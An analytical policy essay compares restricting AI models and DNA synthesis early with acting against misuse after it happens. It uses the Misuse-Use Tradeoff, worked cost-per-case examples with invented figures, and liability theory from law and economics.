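Screening is a narrower restriction, because a customer who orders an unremarkable sequence may notice only the identity check. Free screening software has also lowered the cost to suppliers. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Such ratios depend heavily on how likely the analyst thinks a rare disaster is. Some of the work also falls on people other than suppliers. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the US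 policy to add greatly to the workload of biosafety officers.

Benchtop machines are the nearest physical equivalent to open-weight models, because a laboratory that owns one no longer has to order DNA from a company. But regulators can require the machines to have a built-in check. Under the US policy, a new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Older machines are more like models that people have already downloaded, although there are far fewer of these machines and they can't be copied like files.

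Restricting a physical input can still fail, as it did when methamphetamine producers found new sources of their ingredients. But those producers ran ongoing businesses and had years to adjust. Someone planning a single attack has less opportunity to learn from refused orders, particularly if the supplier reports those orders to the authorities.

### Using both when the worst outcome is very large

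If a government can impose only one restriction, screening DNA orders looks better than restricting AI models, because synthetic DNA is harder to replace and screening burdens fewer people. Whether restricting models as well is worth the added burden depends on how bad the worst outcome could be.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without either restriction there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills ten million people, so the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that screening prevents 80% of such attacks, restricting models prevents 30%, and the two work independently.

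| Restrictions in place | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 |
| Models only | 700 |
| Screening only | 200 |
| Both | 140 |

Adding model restrictions to screening saves 60 expected lives a year if screening works and 300 if it doesn't, so the restrictions also serve as insurance. But if the worst attack would kill 1,000 people instead of ten million, adding them to working screening saves 0.006 expected lives a year, which would hardly justify refusing questions from researchers trying to develop treatments.

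The two restrictions are unlikely to be fully independent. Better AI design tools can make the models more dangerous and also make the screening software less reliable, as the redesigned proteins did before the update. Both restrictions could then fail at once, and the combined protection would be weaker than the table implies. Regular testing of the software reduces this risk, and the US policy makes NIST responsible for that testing.

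Timing is another reason to use both. The US policy does not take full effect until October 2027, about ten months from now, while open-weight models have recently trailed hosted ones in general ability by four to six months. Models as capable as today's best hosted ones could therefore be free to download before US screening is fully in place. Restrictions on hosted models can cover part of that period but probably not all of it, so speeding up screening may do more good than tightening refusals.

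Gronvall regards screening as necessary but also wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness. These measures can't prevent an attack and may come too late for the first victims. But they don't depend on knowing who the attacker is, which model they used or where they got their materials. They would also help in a natural pandemic, where there is no supplier to regulate.

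## Comparing the cost of acting early and acting late

A restriction's cost per case of harm prevented depends partly on how many legitimate users it burdens and how easily misusers get around it. A government can estimate that cost and compare it with the cost of acting on the harm directly.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell measure the Misuse-Use Tradeoff by multiplying two ratios. The *Value Ratio* compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

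Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average benefit of a use)

The *Targetedness Ratio* compares a restriction's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse / average effect on a caught use)

The product of the two is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate benefit lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, not counting the cost of enforcement.

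Anderljung and Hazell also define the Targetedness Ratio in words, as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in harm. This inverts the formula, so a well-targeted restriction would score low instead of high. In the rest of the paper, they treat a high ratio as good, which fits the formula.

Suppose an image generator receives a million legitimate requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and each harmful picture does 200 times as much harm as each legitimate one does good, so the Value Ratio is 0.2. A filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the legitimate ones. Blocked legitimate users lose the whole benefit, but half of the blocked misusers get their picture elsewhere. The Targetedness Ratio is therefore 30 × 0.5 = 15, and the product of the two ratios is 3.

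In this example, the harm the filter prevents is three times the benefit it destroys, even though 97% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Anderljung and Hazell expect filters on image requests to block many legitimate ones. Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how harmful the misuse is as well as on the share of blocked requests that are legitimate.

Both totals should include effects on other people. For instance, if academics lose access to a model, society becomes less able to find the model's faults. Preventing misuse can also benefit everyone. Spam filters, for example, keep email usable. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it.

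### Why later action is often better targeted

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later action because more of the facts are known by then. A question about the best way to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the model's developer often can't tell which, while someone investigating a break-in can. The law mostly deals with deliberate harm this way, by punishing crimes after people commit them.

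*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, reaches a similar conclusion. It divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and argues that restrictions at earlier stages are less targeted. A limit on advanced chips affects medical research as much as weapons development, while a company can forbid customers to make political advertisements with its AI tools without restricting other political speech.

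This precision requires somebody to monitor particular uses, which is difficult on a large scale. Context also matters less for some harms than for others. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful whoever makes them, so a developer does not need to know the user's purpose before blocking them.

Anderljung and Hazell make three exceptions to their preference for later action, one of which is for cases where later action is weak. Countries have no good defence against nuclear weapons, for example, so they try to stop them from spreading. Later action is also weak against some AI-generated content. Rescorla notes that platforms can't reliably detect much of it, and that they detect even AI-generated sexual images of children imperfectly.

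Another exception is when the harm is very large. The harm may exceed the benefit, as with DeepNude, an app designed to undress people in photographs. A complete ban that nobody evades ends all use and all misuse, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1, and it is worthwhile if the Value Ratio is above 1. The harm may also be severe but smaller than the total benefit. Drug-discovery software probably does more good than harm, but the risk that someone will use it to design poisons justifies spending heavily on a restriction that spares legitimate research.

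The remaining exception is a restriction that hardly affects legitimate users. For example, a provider can record a model's outputs so that police with a warrant can trace a harmful one. It can also judge users by their pattern of requests. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 3% of legitimate requests, and the provider investigates only accounts with at least five flags in 20 requests. If the errors are random, it will investigate about one in 4,000 legitimate users.

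The errors mostly affect people such as security researchers, so this method works best if the provider can also verify their occupations.

Filtering the training data can also be a targeted restriction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it may work better against complex misuse, such as help with weapons, than against simple misuse, such as offensive text.

### Cost per case prevented

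The Misuse-Use Tradeoff leaves out the cost of enforcement and does not compare a restriction with the alternatives. The following formula does both. It is a simplification devised for this comparison, not a published result:

cost per case prevented = (enforcement cost + collateral cost) / [cases through the enabler × share blocked × (1 − share of those blocked who switch)]

For a downstream measure, the equivalent figure is its total cost divided by the number of cases it prevents.

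In an invented example, 1,000 cases of misuse a year all depend on one enabler. An upstream restriction costs $2 million to enforce and $4 million in lost legitimate use. It blocks 60% of the cases, but half of the people blocked switch to another route. The restriction therefore prevents 300 cases, at $20,000 each. A downstream programme costs $3 million and prevents 200 cases, at $15,000 each.

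Downstream action is cheaper per case in this example, but the result depends heavily on substitution:

| Share of blocked people who switch | Cases prevented upstream | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | $10,000 |
| One third | 400 | $15,000 |
| Half | 300 | $20,000 |
| Three quarters | 150 | $40,000 |
| Nine tenths | 60 | $100,000 |

Restricting the prerequisite becomes the cheaper option if fewer than a third of people switch to an alternative. Officials rarely know this share in advance, and it can vary widely even for one kind of restriction. When banks closed the accounts of shops advertised in spam, many sellers of counterfeit software stopped trading, while most sellers of medicines moved to another bank. A government that can't predict the share could start with a limited trial and count how many people switch.

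Better targeting can also change the result. If the restriction's designers halve the collateral cost to $2 million, each case costs about $13,300 to prevent, which is less than the downstream figure. They could spend up to $500,000 a year more on enforcement, such as checking users' credentials, before losing that advantage.

Legitimate users can switch too, so a restriction does less harm to them. A customer who gets the same picture from another generator loses only a few minutes. When misusers can easily replace an enabler, everyone else often can too, so a restriction that achieves little may also do little harm. The worst case is a restriction that misusers can evade but legitimate users can't, perhaps because they obey the law or their employer has approved only one product.

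The answer also depends on what officials count as a case. American restrictions on cold medicines closed many home methamphetamine labs without detectably reducing use of the drug. Their cost might look reasonable for preventing fires and toxic waste but very high for preventing drug use.

A measure that costs more per case prevented can still be the better choice if it prevents more cases. In the original example, upstream action prevents 100 more cases than downstream action and costs $3 million more, which is $30,000 for each extra case prevented. A government that can choose only one measure should prefer upstream action if preventing a case is worth more than $30,000. Preventing a case is worth more when the harm is severe, which is one reason severe harms favour acting early.

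The formula assumes that misusers do not influence one another. If misuse spreads from person to person, preventing one case can prevent others, so the true cost per case prevented is lower than the formula gives.

### Enablers that serve several harms

Restricting one enabler can prevent several kinds of harm at once. Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, draws a similar distinction in policing between enforcement that targets a single type of offence and enforcement, such as an officer on patrol, that can catch many types of offender.

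Suppose the enabler in the example serves three harms, each with 1,000 cases a year, and the restriction works equally well against all of them. It prevents 900 cases for the same $6 million, or $6,667 per case. If each harm needs its own downstream programme, the downstream cost stays at $15,000 per case. The restriction is then cheaper unless more than about 78% of the people blocked switch to a substitute.

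Something that enables many kinds of misuse, such as internet access, usually has many legitimate uses too. The best things to restrict are those that enable several harms but that few legitimate users need, such as methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

The share who switch can also differ widely between harms with the same overall average. If the shares are 10%, 50% and 90%, the restriction still prevents 900 cases, but 540 of them come from the first harm and only 60 from the third. People planning the most serious harms may be the most determined to find another route. In that case, most of the prevented cases would be less serious, and officials should calculate the cost for each harm separately.

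### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Lawmakers also have to decide who should be responsible for preventing a harm. Accident law often chooses the *least-cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. American law on credit card fraud has this effect. Cardholders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, so card companies bear most of the losses and have a reason to invest in security. An individual cardholder could not affordably build a fraud-detection system.

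People often disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a person who follows false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the service could have added a warning, the platform that distributed the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it.

For deliberate misuse, Curl and Rozenshtein lean towards holding the user responsible, because the user chooses to do harm. For material that is harmful in any context, they suggest *joint and several liability* may be appropriate. This lets a victim recover the whole loss from any company or person in the chain that produced the material, so each has a reason to prevent the harm.

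Holding the user responsible works only if the authorities can find the user and impose a penalty large enough to deter misuse. If someone gains $1,000 from a misuse and the police catch one offender in 100, the fine has to be at least $100,000 to remove the expected profit, and many offenders could not pay it. Curl and Rozenshtein point to research showing that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so spending money on detection may deter more misuse than raising fines.

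Where penalties are weak, physically preventing an act can be better than punishing it. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a reservoir, where a fence costs less than stationing police around the water to catch polluters. But physically preventing bad driving would take a police officer in every car, so governments punish bad drivers instead.

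A government can also punish a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. In another of Shavell's examples, an offender gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. To deter the act, the penalty has to exceed 500 if the law punishes only the harm, but only 50 if it punishes the act every time. A law against making sexual deepfakes could therefore deter people who could never pay for the harm of a widely shared picture, if investigators can find out who made it.

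Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares regulation before harm with liability after it according to who knows more about the risk, whether offenders could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each approach costs to run. Acting early is more attractive when the government knows more about the danger than the people creating it. When it knows less, waiting for harm gives it better evidence of which acts are dangerous.

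With AI, this knowledge is often divided between the developer and the user. A developer may know that a model can write working attack software, while only the user knows what the software is for. This favours restrictions that require users to disclose information, such as their employer or professional qualifications, over restrictions that rely on the developer to guess the user's purpose.

A government can supervise a handful of chip designers or cloud companies more easily than thousands of app makers. But if new suppliers can enter the market easily, rules that bind only the established ones may drive customers to less careful competitors. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it burdens those who comply and gives a false impression of oversight.

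### Harms and releases that nobody can undo

Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable for irreversible harms, because compensation can't bring back someone who has died and a court can't reverse an election after discovering that a fake video affected the result. Prevention also matters more for fast-moving harms, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, where a response may come too late.

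Because publishing a model's weights is irreversible as well, it can be worth waiting if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose a developer believes that a new model has a 10% chance of enabling misuse that costs $1 billion, and that six months of testing will show whether it does. Waiting would cost $50 million in lost use. Publishing the weights now has an expected loss of $100 million, so waiting is better. But if the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it after the first $20 million of harm, releasing it now has an expected loss of $2 million and is better than waiting.

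Being able to withdraw a model can substitute for restricting access to it, but only if someone notices the harm early and the first incident is not itself a catastrophe. Delaying access can also cause irreversible losses. If a model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients may die during the delay.

### When a delay is worth paying for

Open-weight models have recently matched leading hosted models within months, so restricting access often only delays misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer*. Defenders can use this time to repair software, improve disease monitoring or stockpile protective equipment.

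Toner argues against trying to extend this period indefinitely. Once one developer has built a model with a given ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A restriction then has to cover more people and more ordinary computers, but it becomes less effective. If the cost in the example doubled to $12 million and the share who switch rose from 50% to 80%, the cost per case prevented would rise from $20,000 to $100,000.

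A temporary restriction may also postpone cases without preventing them. Suppose all 300 people stopped by the restriction would try again once they can download a suitable model. If defenders have by then fixed the flaws that 60% of these people would have used, the delay and the repairs together prevent 180 cases. The restriction then costs about $33,300 per case prevented, excluding the repairs, which should also be included in its budget.

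Toner supports short delays. Toner also supports better forecasting of what models will soon be able to do, because earlier warning gives defenders more time without restricting anyone. But Toner accepts that the time may be too short. For example, a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking.

Curl and Rozenshtein similarly recommend strengthening defences over weakening attackers where possible, since restrictions encourage people to develop alternatives and can make those alternatives appear sooner. American limits on chip exports, for instance, may have pushed Chinese companies to develop AI methods that need less computing power.

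### Who pays and who gains control

Acting early and acting late put costs on different people, which a comparison of total costs does not show. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, developers pay for early restrictions at first and usually pass the cost on to customers. If the law acts late, victims bear the harm and then have to seek compensation, which can be slow, expensive and uncertain. People who can't afford a lawyer may get nothing, and when many people each lose a small amount, there may never be a lawsuit.

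Official budgets often leave out victims' costs, so a programme can look cheap when victims do much of its work. If the downstream programme in the example requires each of the 1,000 victims to spend $2,000 on reporting the misuse and getting legal help, its total cost rises from $3 million to $5 million. It then costs $25,000 per case prevented, more than the upstream restriction.

Early restrictions give power to whoever decides on access, and they can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply with complicated rules. A few dominant companies may then gain enough political influence to weaken the rules that apply to them. However, competition among many developers can lead them to spend less on safety.

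These effects are hard to quantify, and a one-year estimate will mostly miss them. They are a reason to make restrictions narrow and temporary. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that blanket or permanent limits on access could centralise control and leave society less resilient. It argues for giving defenders access first. A restriction that expires unless officials renew it would also force them to check whether it still prevents enough harm.

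### When to combine the two

Regulators who act before harm occurs may misjudge the risk. If action waits until after the harm, the people who caused it may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that these weaknesses generally make a combination of regulation and liability better than either alone.

In the example, suppose the downstream programme prevents 20% of the cases that reach it. The upstream restriction prevents 300 of the 1,000 cases, and the downstream programme then prevents 140 of the remaining 700. Together they prevent 440 cases for $9 million. The downstream programme alone would prevent 200, so adding the upstream restriction prevents another 240, at $25,000 each.

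If preventing a case is worth between $15,000 and $25,000, the government should run only the downstream programme, and if it is worth more than $25,000, the government should add the upstream restriction. The upstream restriction alone is never the best choice if the government can afford both.

Early action may also make later action cheaper. If the downstream programme's costs fall in proportion to the number of cases it handles, they drop from $3 million to $2.1 million. The net cost of adding the restriction is then $5.1 million, or $21,250 per extra case prevented.

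These figures assume that the two measures work independently. They may instead stop the same people, or one may make the other more effective:

| How the measures interact | Cases prevented by both | Cost of each case that upstream action adds |
|---|---|---|
| The downstream programme stops only people whom the restriction would also stop | 300 | $60,000 |
| They work independently | 440 | $25,000 |
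| The restriction doubles the programme's success rate | 580 | $15,800 |

Two measures are likely to overlap if both mainly deter people who act on impulse. For example, removing a nudify app from a store and threatening its users with prosecution might each stop the same curious teenagers but fail to stop more determined users.

Early and late measures reinforce each other if the early one gives investigators information. Identity checks may not stop a determined misuser from opening an account, but they can help police find that person later. Anderljung and Hazell describe a technique that puts a different hidden fingerprint in the pictures from each copy of an image model. A platform that finds a harmful picture could then help trace it to a particular user, and legitimate users would hardly notice the fingerprint.

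An early restriction adds little if later action already works well. If the downstream programme prevented 90% of the cases, only 100 would remain, and the restriction would prevent 30 of them at $200,000 per case. Similarly, treating other infections can prevent very little HIV transmission from people whose antiretroviral drugs already suppress the virus. Conversely, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) describes early restrictions as "less redundant" where other measures are not very effective.

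Officials who judge each measure separately may also reject a useful combination. If a seller of counterfeit goods can take card payments through either of two banks, closing one account prevents no sales. Each closure therefore looks like a waste of money, even though closing both accounts would stop the payments. Officials should estimate the cost per case both for each restriction and for the whole set needed to close the main routes.
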